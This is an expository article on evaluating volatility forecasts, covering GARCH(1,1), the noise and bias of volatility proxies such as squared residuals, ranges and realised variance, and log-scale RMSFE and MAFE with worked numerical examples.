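# Scoring variance forecasts against noisy volatility proxies: log-scale errors, squared residuals and moving averages

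## Conditional variance and why its forecasts cannot be checked directly

The conditional variance of a quantity such as a share return or a wind speed is the variance of its next value given everything known beforehand. A forecast of it describes how far the next value is likely to fall from its prediction. Finance writers usually say volatility, by which some mean the variance and others its square root, the standard deviation. Robert Engle proposed the first widely used model of a changing conditional variance in 1982, and economists have since added hundreds more. Choosing among these models requires scoring their forecasts, but a variance forecast cannot be checked directly, as a temperature forecast can, because the variance is not observed even afterwards.

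Suppose a model forecasts that tomorrow's observation will miss its predicted mean with variance 1, so a miss of about 1 in either direction would be ordinary. If the actual miss is 0.1, its square is 0.01, a hundred times smaller than the forecast variance. This is little evidence that the forecast was wrong. If the misses follow a normal distribution with a variance of exactly 1, about 8 percent of them fall within 0.1 of zero, which is about twenty trading days a year. The observation is also weak evidence for choosing between rival forecasts, even when they differ by a factor of four. A miss of 0.1 is about twice as likely under a variance of 0.25 as under a variance of 1, and about half as likely under a variance of 4 as under a variance of 1.

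Some notation makes the difficulty exact. The residual, ε, is the observation minus its predicted mean. For daily asset returns the predictable part is so small that the residual is roughly the return itself. Wind speed takes more preparation: Meli Chrisko and Otto (2026), in *Spatiotemporal dynamics of wind-speed volatility*, first remove season and trend from the daily readings and then remove whatever the previous day's value predicts. Write h for the conditional variance of the residual and ĥ for a forecast of h. Dividing the residual by the square root of h gives the standardised innovation, z, which has mean 0 and variance 1 on every day, calm or stormy. It follows that

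ε = √h · z, and therefore ε² = h · z².

An observer sees only the residual, not the h and z that produced it. A residual of 0.1 may come from h = 1 and a small draw, z = 0.1, or from h = 0.01 and an ordinary draw, z = 1. The next day has a new z and, in general, a different h, so the observer gets only one draw from each day's distribution.

*Evaluating the Predictive Accuracy of Volatility Models* (Lopez, 1999) opens with Engle's comparison to rain, in which a forecaster can have the probability right even on a day that stays dry. Rain forecasts can be checked by collecting all the days that had a 70 percent forecast and counting the wet ones. Variance forecasts can be checked in a similar way, since the squared residuals on days with ĥ near 1 should average about 1. But this check is weak, because a forecaster who ignores all news and issues the long-run average variance every day also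 passes it.

### Volatility clustering and GARCH(1,1)

If h were constant, averaging the squared residuals would largely solve the problem. With normal residuals and a variance of 1, each squared residual has mean 1 and variance 2, so the average over 250 days has a standard error of √(2/250), or about 0.09. A year of data would be enough to tell a variance of 1 from one of 0.5.

In practice h varies over time. Large changes in a series tend to follow large changes, and small ones follow small ones, a pattern called volatility clustering. Engle (2001), in *GARCH 101*, measured it in a portfolio of American shares and bonds over the ten years to March 2000. Squared returns had a correlation of 0.21 with those of the day before, and still 0.08 with those of fifteen days before. The pattern also appears outside markets. Meli Chrisko and Otto tested whether wind-speed residuals had constant variance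 at 141 stations in northern Italy. The test rejected constant variance at about 91 percent of stations for wind at 10 metres above the ground, and at all of them for wind at 100 metres.

The standard model of this behaviour is GARCH(1,1), which Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986. (The letters stand for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, the last word meaning that the variance is not constant.) It gives the next day's variance as a constant plus a multiple of today's squared residual plus a multiple of today's variance:

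hₜ₊₁ = ω + α·εₜ² + β·hₜ.

The coefficient α sets how strongly the variance reacts to the latest surprise, and β sets how much of the previous period's variance carries over. If α + β is below 1, the variance drifts back towards a long-run level of ω/(1 − α − β).

For a numerical step, take the constants that Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, use in their simulations: ω = 0.05, α = 0.10 and β = 0.85. The long-run variance is then 0.05/0.05 = 1. Start from the case above, with h = 1 today and a residual of 0.1:

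h(tomorrow) = 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.85 × 1 = 0.901.

One extremely quiet day lowers the variance by a tenth. A residual of 3 would have raised it to 0.05 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 1.80. Because a squared residual cannot be negative, the next variance cannot fall below 0.90 from this starting point, but it has no upper limit.

Engle gives a similar example in percentages. The long-run standard deviation is 1 percent a day, yesterday's forecast was 2 percent, and today's unexpected return is 3 percent. Weighting the squares of these figures by 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, then taking the square root of their sum, gives a new forecast of 2.08 percent, only slightly above yesterday's despite the large surprise.

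Fitting the model does not require observing h. For any trial values of ω, α and β, a computer runs the recursion through the data to produce a variance for every day, then calculates how probable the actual residuals are under those variances. It adjusts the three constants until that probability is as high as possible. So tight, highly significant estimates of the constants do not establish how accurately the model forecasts variance.

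### Forecasting out of sample

A model with more parameters can always be made to fit its estimation data more closely, so a good fit to those data is poor evidence of forecasting ability. Forecasters therefore usually divide the sample. They estimate the parameters on a training period, then forecast each day of a later test period using only information available the day before. Such forecasts are called one-step-ahead and out-of-sample.

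Studies divide their data between estimation and testing in different ways. Meli Chrisko and Otto estimated their models once, on data from 2016 to 2020, and kept the constants fixed while forecasting each day of 2021. The variance forecasts still changed daily because each new residual entered the recursion. Djebari, Mehidi and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Oil Volatility through Network Models with GARCH-Informed Correlation Weights*, used a rolling window, in which the estimation period moves forward with the forecasts. They studied monthly crude prices for six OPEC countries, with 450 months in the first window and 53 months left for the test.

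In *A Comparison of Volatility Models*, Hansen and Lunde (2001) fitted 330 models to an exchange rate and to IBM's share price. Most of the models with extra lagged terms had significant coefficients on those terms in the estimation period, but they rarely did better than versions with fewer lags in the evaluation period. None of the 330 convincingly beat GARCH(1,1), although a simpler model without the carry-over term β clearly did worse. Hansen and Lunde suggest that so many variance models are in circulation because researchers cannot observe the variance and so have been unable to identify and drop the poor models.

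A loss function converts each pair of target and forecast into a penalty, such as the squared error, (h − ĥ)², or the absolute error, |h − ĥ|. The evaluator averages this penalty over the test period and ranks the models from lowest average to highest. There is no single correct loss function, and Hansen and Lunde used seven because they held that the right one depends on what the user of the forecast stands to lose.

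### Standing in for the variance

All of these rules use h, which cannot be observed. A volatility proxy, written h̃, is an observable quantity used in place of h. The simplest proxy is the day's squared residual.

Two properties make a proxy good. The first is conditional unbiasedness, which means the proxy should be right on average given everything known the day before. Patton and Sheppard write this as a requirement that the expected value of h̃ given past information equal h on every day. The squared residual meets it because z² averages 1, so ε² = h·z² averages h. Conditioning on past information rules out the long-run average variance as a proxy, because it is right on average over the years but too low in every turbulent month and too high in every calm one.

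The second property is low noise, meaning that the proxy should lie close to h on any particular day. Low noise is worthless without the first property, since the long-run average has no noise but is not conditionally unbiased. The squared residual is conditionally unbiased but extremely noisy. Where intraday data exist, sums of squared returns over short intervals can be much less noisy.

A dispute about whether variance models were useful showed how much the noise matters. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, fitted GARCH(1,1) to five years of daily returns on the Deutschmark and the yen against the dollar, then forecast variance for the next 260 weekdays. The forecasts accounted for 4.7 percent of the variation in squared returns for the mark and 2.6 percent for the yen. Many earlier studies had reported similarly low figures, and some researchers had concluded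 that the models had little practical value.

The right comparison is with what a perfect forecast would have achieved, and the GARCH recursion makes that easy to work out. Write ε² = h + ν, where ν is the part of the squared residual that nobody could have predicted. Feeding the recursion into itself shows that h departs from its long-run level by α times the sum of all past values of ν, each shrunk by a factor of (α + β) for every further day that has passed. Hence the variance of h is α²/(1 − (α + β)²) times the variance of ν, and the share of the variation in ε² that h itself explains is

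α² / (1 − β² − 2αβ).

Andersen and Bollerslev estimated α = 0.068 and β = 0.898 for the mark, and α = 0.104 and β = 0.844 for the yen. With those values, the formula shows that even if the models were exactly true and the forecasts equal to h, the forecasts would explain only 6.5 percent of the variation in squared daily returns for the mark and 9.6 percent for the yen. The daily forecasts explained about half of the variation in sums of squared five-minute returns. Andersen and Bollerslev concluded that the models forecast well and that the problem was judging them against squared daily returns.

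Choosing between models depends only on their ranking, so low absolute scores do no harm if every model's score is lowered equally. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, asks whether the proxy gives the same ranking as the true variance would. The two rankings can differ even when the proxy is unbiased.

On a single day, squared error against the squared residual ε² can rank a wrong variance forecast above a perfect one. Suppose the true variance is 1 every day and the residuals are normal. Forecaster A predicts 1, which is correct, and forecaster B predicts 0.5. On a day when the residual is 0.1, the penalties are (0.01 − 1)² = 0.98 for A and (0.01 − 0.5)² = 0.24 for B, so B scores better. B scores better whenever ε² is below 0.75, which happens on 61 percent of days. The average penalties are as follows.

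| Penalty against ε² | A (forecast 1, correct) | B (forecast 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Average absolute error | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Squared error ranks A first in the long run because it penalizes B heavily on the few days with large residuals. Absolute error gives those days less weight and ranks B first, and more data would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. Evaluators often choose absolute error because a few extreme days cannot dominate it, but Patton shows that such caution can lead them to prefer an inferior forecast.

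Even squared error needs a long enough test, because over 50 days it would still put B ahead about one time in ten. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) examines how likely a given proxy is to produce the wrong order in a finite sample, which a result about long-run averages does not establish. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) also addresses this concern, with tests for comparing forecasts of a mean, which include variance forecasts when the squared return is the target. The tests remain valid in large samples with any conditionally unbiased proxy, but a noisy proxy makes them less able to detect a real difference, so the paper recommends using the most accurate proxy available.

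### Who relies on the scores

Banks use variance forecasts to set limits on risk, so a poor variance model can leave them with the wrong reserve. Engle's example is a portfolio of $1,000,000 on 23 March 2000, shortly before a sharp fall in American shares. GARCH(1,1) gave a standard deviation of 1.46 percent for the next day, against an average of 0.83 percent over the previous decade. Under a normal distribution, the GARCH forecast meant that the portfolio should lose more than $33,977 on only one day in a hundred. The ten-year average would have put that threshold at about $19,300.

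Investors need variances, and the covariances between assets, to divide money among holdings and to hedge them. Options traders need variances to set prices. Wind-power producers use the variance to decide how wide a margin to put around tomorrow's expected output in markets where forecast errors bring financial penalties. According to Meli Chrisko and Otto, decisions about turbine shutdowns and maintenance schedules also depend on it.

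Much recent work on networks of related series scores forecasts on the logarithmic scale, where being too high or too low by a factor of two counts the same. The usual scores are the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) and the mean absolute forecast error (MAFE), both computed from the difference between log ĥ and log h̃. Meli Chrisko, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Spatiotemporal Volatility Models*, apply them to 16 large American stocks, with squared returns as the proxy because they lacked intraday data. Djebari and colleagues do the same for oil. *Network Time Series Models for Multivariate Volatility Forecasting* (2026) uses MAFE for the logarithm of realised volatility, citing its resistance to extreme errors.

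Meli Chrisko and Otto score their wind forecasts against two main proxies, the daily squared residual and a much smoother exponentially weighted moving average of squared residuals. For wind at 10 metres, a model with links between neighbouring stations has the lowest RMSFE against the squared residual, but plain GARCH(1,1) has the lowest against the moving average. Each model's forecasts were the same in both comparisons, so the change in ranking came from the proxy. Anyone choosing a model from these scores has to know when a better score means a better variance forecast.

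## Building a proxy from squared residuals, ranges or intraday data

The choice of proxy usually depends on the available data. With one reading a day, the evaluator has to use the squared residual. Daily highs and lows allow a proxy based on the day's range, and intraday prices allow a realised variance. Under ideal conditions all three are right on average, but their errors differ greatly in size.

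### One reading a day

The squared residual, h·z², is right on average as long as the predicted mean is right. Its error on any day is h·(z² − 1), and the variance of that error is

h² · (κ − 1),

where κ is the average of z⁴, known as the kurtosis of z. A normal distribution has κ = 3, so the error variance is 2h². The standard error is then 1.41h, larger than the quantity the proxy is supposed to measure. Fat tails make matters worse: if z follows a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, κ is 6 and the error variance is 5h².

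### The high-low range

A share that climbs 3 percent by noon and closes at its opening price has a squared return of zero for the day. The range, which is the log of the day's highest price minus the log of its lowest, reflects the climb.

Turning a range into a variance requires a model of how the price moves. Suppose the log price follows a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, with no drift and a constant variance through the day. Then, by Michael Parkinson's 1980 formulas, the squared range averages 4·log 2·h, or about 2.77h. Patton therefore multiplies the range by 0.6006 before squaring it, which makes the result unbiased. Its error variance is about 0.41h², a fifth of the squared residual's.

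The constant 0.6006 holds only for that price process, which Patton counts as a drawback of the range. The constant also assumes that the price is recorded continuously. *Forecasting the Volatility of Energy Transition Metals* (Bastianin, Li and Shamsudin, 2025) applies it to monthly data on 16 metals, taking the high and low from the daily prices in each month. A month has only about 21 daily prices, and these will miss the extremes between them. On a random walk of 20 steps, the expected range is about 15 percent smaller than on the continuous path, so the adjusted squared range is roughly a quarter too low.

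### Returns within the day

Now split the day into m equal intervals, and keep the assumptions of no drift and constant variance. Each interval's return is normal with variance h/m. Its square has mean h/m and, by the rule for the squared residual, variance 2(h/m)². Realised variance adds up m of these independent squares, so its mean is m · h/m = h and its error variance is

m · 2(h/m)² = 2h²/m.

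The squared return for the whole day is the case m = 1. On the New York Stock Exchange, which is open six and a half hours a day, half-hour returns give m = 13 and five-minute returns give m = 78.

| Proxy | Error variance | Standard error | Chance of falling between h/2 and 2h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residual (m = 1) | 2h² | 1.41h | 32% |
| Adjusted squared range | 0.41h² | 0.64h | 74% |
| Realised variance, m = 13 | 0.15h² | 0.39h | 91% |
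| Realised variance, m = 78 | 0.026h² | 0.16h | over 99.9% |

The last column is calculated from the distributions that the same assumptions imply. Even if the forecast were perfect, two in three squared residuals would differ from it by more than a factor of two.

By these formulas, the range is about as precise a proxy as five intraday returns. Andersen and Bollerslev found in their simulations that a scaled range did somewhat better, about matching returns taken every two or three hours around the clock. They also let the variance drift during the day and found that the 1/m rule still held almost exactly. For a simulated exchange rate resembling the mark's, the mean squared measurement error fell from 1.138 with daily returns to 0.048 with hourly returns and 0.004 with five-minute returns.

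Proxies rank in the same order on real prices. In *Ranking and Combining Volatility Proxies for Garch and Stochastic Volatility Models*, de Vilder and Visser (2008) compared proxies over 4,575 trading days of S&P 500 futures. They treat the log of a proxy as the log of the true volatility plus a measurement error. If the two are independent, their variances add, and since the true volatility is the same for every proxy, the proxy whose log varies least has the smallest error variance. For proxies on the standard-deviation scale, the variance of the log was 0.064 with five-minute returns, 0.117 with half-hour returns, 0.161 for the range and 0.611 for the absolute daily return. The method cannot detect a proxy that is too high by the same factor every day, because a constant factor does not change the variance of the log.

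### The ceiling on R²

R² was the main statistic in the dispute over whether GARCH forecasts were any good. Researchers regressed squared returns on a constant and the variance forecast, and R² is the share of the variation in squared returns that the fitted line accounts for. Andersen and Bollerslev cite earlier studies in which R² ranged from 0.001 to 0.045 for five weekly exchange rates, and from 0.003 to 0.106 for stocks and bonds in America and Japan.

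No forecast could have scored much higher. A perfect one, equal to h every day, has an R² of Var(h)/Var(ε²). Writing E for an average over all days, and using ε² = h·z², this becomes

R² = (E[h²] − E[h]²) / (κ·E[h²] − E[h]²).

Without the E[h]² terms, the ratio would be 1/κ. Subtracting the same positive amount from the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 makes it smaller, so R² is less than 1/κ. This ceiling is one third for normal innovations and one sixth for the t distribution with six degrees of freedom. Here κ is the kurtosis of returns given the past, which is smaller than the kurtosis of returns pooled across calm and turbulent days. The ceiling applies to any variance model, as long as the fourth moment of returns is finite. In actual markets, R² is well below this ceiling because h varies only moderately around its average, which is why Andersen and Bollerslev's estimates imply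 limits below 0.10.

They then kept the same daily forecasts for 1992–93 and changed only the proxy, which they built from 74,880 five-minute returns over 260 weekdays. The simulated columns below give the R² that the GARCH forecasts would achieve if the exchange rates followed the continuous-time version of the model.

| Returns per day | Mark, actual | Mark, simulated | Yen, actual | Yen, simulated |
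|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.089 |
| 3 (eight-hour) | 0.133 | 0.151 | 0.095 | 0.198 |
| 24 (hourly) | 0.331 | 0.383 | 0.237 | 0.419 |
| 288 (five-minute) | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.392 | 0.488 |
| Perfect measurement | – | 0.495 | – | 0.495 |

(The paper's text gives the first yen figure as 0.026.) The mark results closely match the theory. The yen results are lower, partly because of a few sharp rises in the currency. Removing the two most volatile days raises the five-minute figure from 0.392 to 0.456. Even with perfect measurement, R² stays near one half, mainly because the forecasts rely on past daily returns, which are too noisy to show how high the variance already is when the day begins.

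In the simulations for the mark, the average squared difference between the GARCH forecast and the squared return was 1.221, compared with 0.084 between the forecast and the variance itself. So about 93 percent of the apparent forecast error was noise in the proxy.

However, doubling every forecast or every value of the proxy leaves R² unchanged. A high R² against five-minute data is therefore good evidence that forecasts rise and fall with the variance, but it is no evidence that either the forecasts or the proxy have the right level.

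### When realised variance has the wrong average

The day's return is the sum of the returns within it, so squaring it gives

(r₁ + … + rₘ)² = (r₁² + … + rₘ²) + 2 × (the products of all pairs of different returns).

Realised variance is the sum of squared intraday returns. It leaves out the products of different intraday returns, which are part of the squared daily return. If no intraday return helps to predict another, these products average zero, so leaving them out removes noise without changing the average. If the returns are correlated, realised variance is biased.

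Trading creates such correlation. Sellers receive the bid price and buyers pay the slightly higher ask, so recorded prices bounce between the two even when the value of the share is not moving. Suppose h is 1 in squared percentage points, and each recorded price is 0.05 percent above or below the true one at random. The bounce adds 0.0025 to the variance of each recorded price and 0.005 to that of each return, which is the difference between two prices. Summing m squared returns over the day therefore gives a bias of 0.005m. This is 0.065 with half-hour returns, 0.39 with five-minute returns and 1.95 with one-minute returns, nearly twice h. If prices were off by only 0.01 percent, as they might be for a very heavily traded share, the biases would be 25 times smaller.

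Pollok (2022) points out in *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* that sampling less often reduces the bias but raises the noise. Thinly traded assets are the hardest case because their spreads are wide and many short intervals contain no trades. Andersen and Bollerslev studied an easier market, using bid-ask midpoints for currencies that trade all day and leaving out weekends.

Share prices also change while the exchange is closed, so realised variance from trading hours covers only part of the variance from one close to the next. Pollok warns that the missing part can be substantial. If a fifth of the variance arises overnight, realised variance averages 0.8h, and dividing it by 0.8 corrects the average over the whole sample. But on the night before an important announcement, the overnight share may be much larger than a fifth, and the proxy will then be too low. Adding the squared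 overnight return instead corrects the average every day, but makes the proxy noisier. In this example, the overnight part has an error variance of 2 × (0.2h)² = 0.08h², and the 78 five-minute returns contribute 2 × (0.8h)²/78 = 0.016h². The total of 0.096h² is about what 21 intraday returns would give if they covered the full day, but it is still about a twentieth of the error variance of the squared residual.

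Even a perfect record of the day's price movements would not reproduce h, because the forecast concerns the variance expected at the start of the day, while the record also reflects news that arrived later. Under standard assumptions the difference averages zero, so it adds noise but not bias. This noise is not negligible. De Vilder and Visser estimated that a proxy combining the highs, lows and absolute returns over ten-minute intervals outperformed the square root of the day's exact variation by 25 percent.

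Bias is more serious than noise when the aim is to rank forecasts, because averaging over more days does not remove it. In the five-minute example above, h is 1 and the proxy averages 1.39. If forecaster A correctly predicts 1 and forecaster B predicts 1.3, the noise in the proxy adds the same amount to both average squared errors. The rest of the error is (1.39 − 1)² = 0.152 for A and (1.39 − 1.3)² = 0.008 for B, so B wins. Squared error protects the ranking from noise in an unbiased proxy, but not from bias. *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic* (Nagata and Oya, 2012) challenges the usual practice of trusting realised variance by showing that bias from trading frictions can put competing models in the wrong order. It proposes a different notion of robustness and a comparison method that allow for this bias.

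### Checking a proxy against squared returns

Because the squared residual is noisy but unbiased, it can serve as a check on the level of a better proxy. The simplest check is whether ε² − h̃ averages zero over the sample. Many researchers instead regress ε² on the proxy and test whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Sucarrat (2020), in *Identification of Volatility Proxies as Expectations of Squared Financial Return*, shows that noise in the proxy, which is the explanatory variable here, pulls the slope towards zero. In one of his simulations, an unbiased proxy had a slope of 0.38. With enough data, the regression test is certain to reject such a proxy. Testing whether the average gap is zero gave nearly correct rejection rates in most of his simulations with 500 observations, but was less reliable when large measurement errors persisted from day to day.

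Sucarrat also asks that the ratio ε²/h̃ average 1 and that past information not predict it. An unbiased proxy can fail this condition. If h is always 1 and a proxy is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, independently of the return, the proxy is unbiased, but the ratio averages (2 + 0.67)/2 = 1.33. The condition also does not measure precision, since even the noisy squared residual meets it exactly because the ratio of ε² to itself is always 1.

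He tested twelve proxies from three well-known studies, and six failed at the 10 percent level. Four had an average ratio different from 1, and five had a ratio that was correlated from one day to the next; three failed both tests. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because a sound proxy would fail at least one of two independent tests at this level 19 percent of the time, or about two proxies in twelve.

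Andersen and Bollerslev's five-minute proxy for the mark was probably too high, since its average ratio was 0.810 and the average-gap test also indicated bias. Their R² results still hold because a constant factor does not affect R², but the bias would have distorted any squared errors computed with the proxy. Hansen and Lunde's later version of the same series, rescaled using the factor 0.8418, had an average ratio of 0.962.

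Sucarrat corrects a proxy by multiplying it by its average ratio, or by a ratio predicted from the day before. Multiplying by the average ratio corrected the average of all four proxies that had the wrong one, and reduced the bias of three. The fourth, for IBM shares, had been unbiased, and the correction gave it an average gap of 0.844. The predicted ratio reduced the bias of only one proxy out of five and noticeably increased that of three others. Sucarrat treats the ratio condition as a minimum requirement for a proxy. But when forecasts are ranked by squared error, conditional unbiasedness is what preserves the order, so rescaling the IBM proxy would probably do more harm than good.

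### Errors in the predicted mean

All of this takes the residual as given, but the residual is itself the output of a model. Suppose the true mean of the next observation is μ and the mean model predicts μ̂. Write d = μ − μ̂. The computed residual is ε + d, and because past data fix d before the day begins while ε averages zero, the average of its square is

h + d².

A wrong mean therefore adds its squared error to the proxy, always upwards.

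For daily returns this hardly matters. With a mean return of 0.05 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent, ignoring the mean inflates the proxy by 0.0025, or a quarter of one percent of the variance. The relative effect grows with the length of the period, because the mean and the variance both grow in proportion to time, while d² grows with the square of time. Over a month of 21 trading days, ignoring the mean inflates the proxy by about 5 percent. Intraday data shrink the problem, because splitting the mean over m returns reduces its total contribution from μ² to μ²/m.

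Wind speed is different because yesterday's wind helps predict today's. Suppose that, after seasonal adjustment, each day's value is 0.6 times the previous day's plus a residual with constant variance h. If an evaluator overlooks this dependence and squares the values themselves, d is 0.6 times the previous day's value. The series has variance h/(1 − 0.36), or 1.56h, so the proxy is 56 percent too high on average. Worse, the excess is largest after an unusually windy or calm day. The squared values therefore show volatility clustering even though h is constant, and a GARCH model will fit this pattern and score well for predicting it.

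Meli Chrisko and Otto avoid the crudest version of the problem by first removing the previous day's influence. Any remaining error enters all their proxies, including the five-day rolling averages of squared residuals they report as an additional check, because averaging d² over several days does not remove it.

Two mean models can also give different targets without either being wrong. A model that uses yesterday's wind at neighbouring stations may predict today's wind better than one that uses only the station's own past, so its residuals have a smaller variance. If the residual variance is 1 under the local model and 0.8 under the neighbour model, a variance forecast of 0.8 is exactly right for the neighbour model's residuals but 20 percent too low for the local model's. A comparison of variance models is fair only if they all forecast the variance of the same residuals, so the evaluator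 has to fix the mean model first.

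## Computing RMSFE and MAFE on the log scale

Given a forecast ĥ and a proxy h̃ for every day of a test period, the evaluator takes the natural logarithm of each and subtracts one from the other. For one series over T days, the two usual scores are

RMSFE = √[ (1/T) · Σₜ (log ĥₜ − log h̃ₜ)² ]

MAFE = (1/T) · Σₜ |log ĥₜ − log h̃ₜ|.

The difference between the logs of the forecast and the proxy is the log of the forecast divided by the proxy, so both scores depend only on that ratio. RMSFE squares the errors, which gives large ones more weight, so it is never smaller than MAFE on the same data.

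For N series, such as weather stations or shares, Meli Chrisko and Otto average over every series and every day before taking the root:

RMSFE = √[ (1/NT) · Σᵢ Σₜ (log ĥᵢₜ − log h̃ᵢₜ)² ]

MAFE = (1/NT) · Σᵢ Σₜ |log ĥᵢₜ − log h̃ᵢₜ|.

With 141 stations and 365 test days, each score is computed from 51,465 errors. Some papers leave out the square root, so they report an RMSFE of 0.5 as a mean squared log error of 0.25. Patton lists this measure as MSE-LOG, and Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting*, use it to score neural-network forecasts of five-minute realised variance for 20 stocks.

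### The case for logs

A variance cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its distribution has a long right tail. If the forecast is 1 and the true variance is 0.5, the plain error is 0.5. If the true variance is 2, the plain error is 1, although the forecast is wrong by a factor of two in both cases. On the log scale, both errors have size 0.69.

Plain errors also grow with the level of the variance. The noise in the squared residual is proportional to h, so a turbulent day brings a larger error than a calm one even when the forecast is equally good. The same happens across series. *Network log-ARCH models for forecasting stock market volatility* (Mattera and Otto, 2023) reports standard deviations of daily returns of 1.07 percent for Johnson & Johnson and 2.32 percent for Boeing, so Boeing's variance is 4.7 times larger. If the forecasts for both shares were 50 percent too high,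 Boeing's squared error would be 22 times larger, and Johnson & Johnson would barely affect the average of the two. On the log scale both errors are log 1.5, or 0.41.

*Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (2024) makes this argument for QLIKE, another loss that depends on a ratio. It argues that additive losses such as squared error unfairly penalise forecasts made in turbulent markets and do not allow comparison across unlike series. But forecast users do not always want equal percentage errors to count equally. A wind-power producer, for example, probably loses more from a 50 percent error at a windy site than from the same error at a calm one.

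The last reason for using the log scale is to keep a few extreme days from deciding the comparison, which is also why evaluators use absolute error. A residual ten times the forecast standard deviation has a squared residual 100 times the forecast variance. If the forecast variance is 1, the squared error is 99², or 9,801, on the variance scale but only (log 100)², or about 21, on the log scale. Meli Chrisko and colleagues report MAFE alongside RMSFE because they regard MAFE as more robust to outliers.

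### Reading a score

The exponential of a log error is the factor by which the forecast and the proxy differ. Errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 correspond to factors of 1.11, 1.65 and 2.72. An RMSFE of 0.5 therefore means that forecasts typically differ from the proxy by a factor of 1.65, in either direction. The exponential of MAFE is exactly the geometric mean of the ratios between forecast and proxy, if each ratio is written with the larger number on top.

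Some papers report forecasts of the standard deviation instead of the variance. Since log √h is half of log h, this halves every error and both scores. An RMSFE of 0.5 for variances becomes 0.25 for standard deviations, which corresponds to a factor of 1.28 in the standard deviation. The forecasts and their ranking are unchanged, but someone comparing scores across papers could easily mistake the lower one for evidence of a better model. Using base-10 instead of natural logs also divides every score by about 2.3.

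### Five days scored by hand

Suppose the forecast is 1.0 on each of five days and the proxy is the squared residual. Since log 1 = 0, each day's log error is −log ε².

| Residual | ε² | Log error | Squared log error | Squared error on the variance scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 21.21 | 0.98 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.92 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 2.25 | −0.81 | 0.66 | 1.56 |
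| 2.0 | 4.00 | −1.39 | 1.92 | 9.00 |

The squared log errors average 5.14, so the RMSFE is √5.14 = 2.27. The absolute log errors average 1.64, which is the MAFE.

The quietest day accounts for 82 percent of the squared log score and 56 percent of the absolute log score. On the variance scale, it accounts for 8 percent of the squared score, and the day with the largest residual accounts for 74 percent. Scores on the log scale are therefore still sensitive to a few unusual days, but to those with very small residuals rather than very large ones.

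Log-scale errors are too sensitive to small residuals. If the first residual had been 0.01 instead of 0.1, the RMSFE would have risen from 2.27 to 4.23 and the MAFE from 1.64 to 2.56, even though the two residuals are almost equally weak evidence about the variance.

### The score of a perfect forecast

An RMSFE of 2.27 corresponds to a factor of nearly ten, which looks terrible. To judge it, one needs to know what the true variance would have scored. Taking logs of ε² = h·z² gives

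log ε² = log h + log z².

If the forecast is perfect, ĥ = h and the log error is

log h − log ε² = −log z².

The variance h cancels, so the expected score of a perfect forecast depends only on the distribution of the standardised innovation z and is the same for a calm series as for a turbulent one.

For normal z, the quantity log z² has mean ψ(1/2) + log 2 = −1.27 and variance π²/2 = 4.93, where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the log of the gamma function. *Recursive variational Gaussian approximation with the Whittle likelihood* (2024) gives the derivation, following work by Esther Ruiz in 1994. The mean is not zero because z² averages 1 and the average of a log is below the log of the average. The expected square of a variable is its variance plus its squared mean, so the perfect-forecast score is

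RMSFE = √(4.93 + 1.27²) = √6.55 = 2.56.

The long-run MAFE of a perfect forecast is 1.76. Days with |z| below 1 contribute 1.514 to this average, and the remaining days contribute 0.244. Over 252 independent days, the RMSFE of a perfect forecast would have a standard error of about 0.2. The standard error is larger over five days, so the RMSFE of 2.27 in the five-day example is not evidence against the forecast.

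The imbalance in that example is also typical. The table shows where the expected squared score of a perfect forecast comes from when z is normal.

| Days | Share of squared log score | Share of squared score on the variance scale |
|---|---|---|
| The quietest 8 percent (\|z\| below 0.1) | 58% | 4% |
| The wildest 8 percent (\|z\| above 1.75) | 3% | 69% |

Fat tails raise the log score further because they come with more residuals near zero, not because of the large residuals. A Student's t distribution scaled to variance 1 needs more values near zero to offset its rare large ones. With six degrees of freedom, |z| is below 0.1 on 9.3 percent of days, against 8.0 percent under normality. With ν degrees of freedom, log z² has mean ψ(1/2) − ψ(ν/2) + log(ν − 2) and variance ψ′(1/2) + ψ′(ν/2), where ψ′ is the derivative of ψ. For ν = 6 these are −1.50 and 5.33, so the perfect-forecast RMSFE is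 √(5.33 + 2.25) = 2.75. The MAFE is 1.95.

Realised variance greatly reduces the problem, because a day's intraday returns are very unlikely to all be near zero. If the day has m independent normal returns with equal variance, then h̃/h is an average of m squared standard normals. The natural log of such an average has mean ψ(m/2) − log(m/2) and variance ψ′(m/2). These are standard formulas, which Lakmini and Vidakovic (2026) use in *LEAF*, a paper on measuring the roughness of a series with wavelets.

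| Proxy | Mean of log(h̃/h) | Variance of log(h̃/h) | Perfect-forecast RMSFE | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residual, normal z | −1.27 | 4.93 | 2.56 | 12.9 |
| Squared residual, t with 6 degrees of freedom | −1.50 | 5.33 | 2.75 | 15.7 |
| Realised variance, m = 13 | −0.08 | 0.166 | 0.42 | 1.51 |
| Realised variance, m = 78 | −0.01 | 0.026 | 0.16 | 1.18 |

The bottom two rows assume an unbiased proxy. If a fifth of the variance arises overnight and the proxy omits it, every log error shifts by log 0.8 = −0.22, and the RMSFE of a perfect forecast with 78 returns rises from 0.16 to 0.29.

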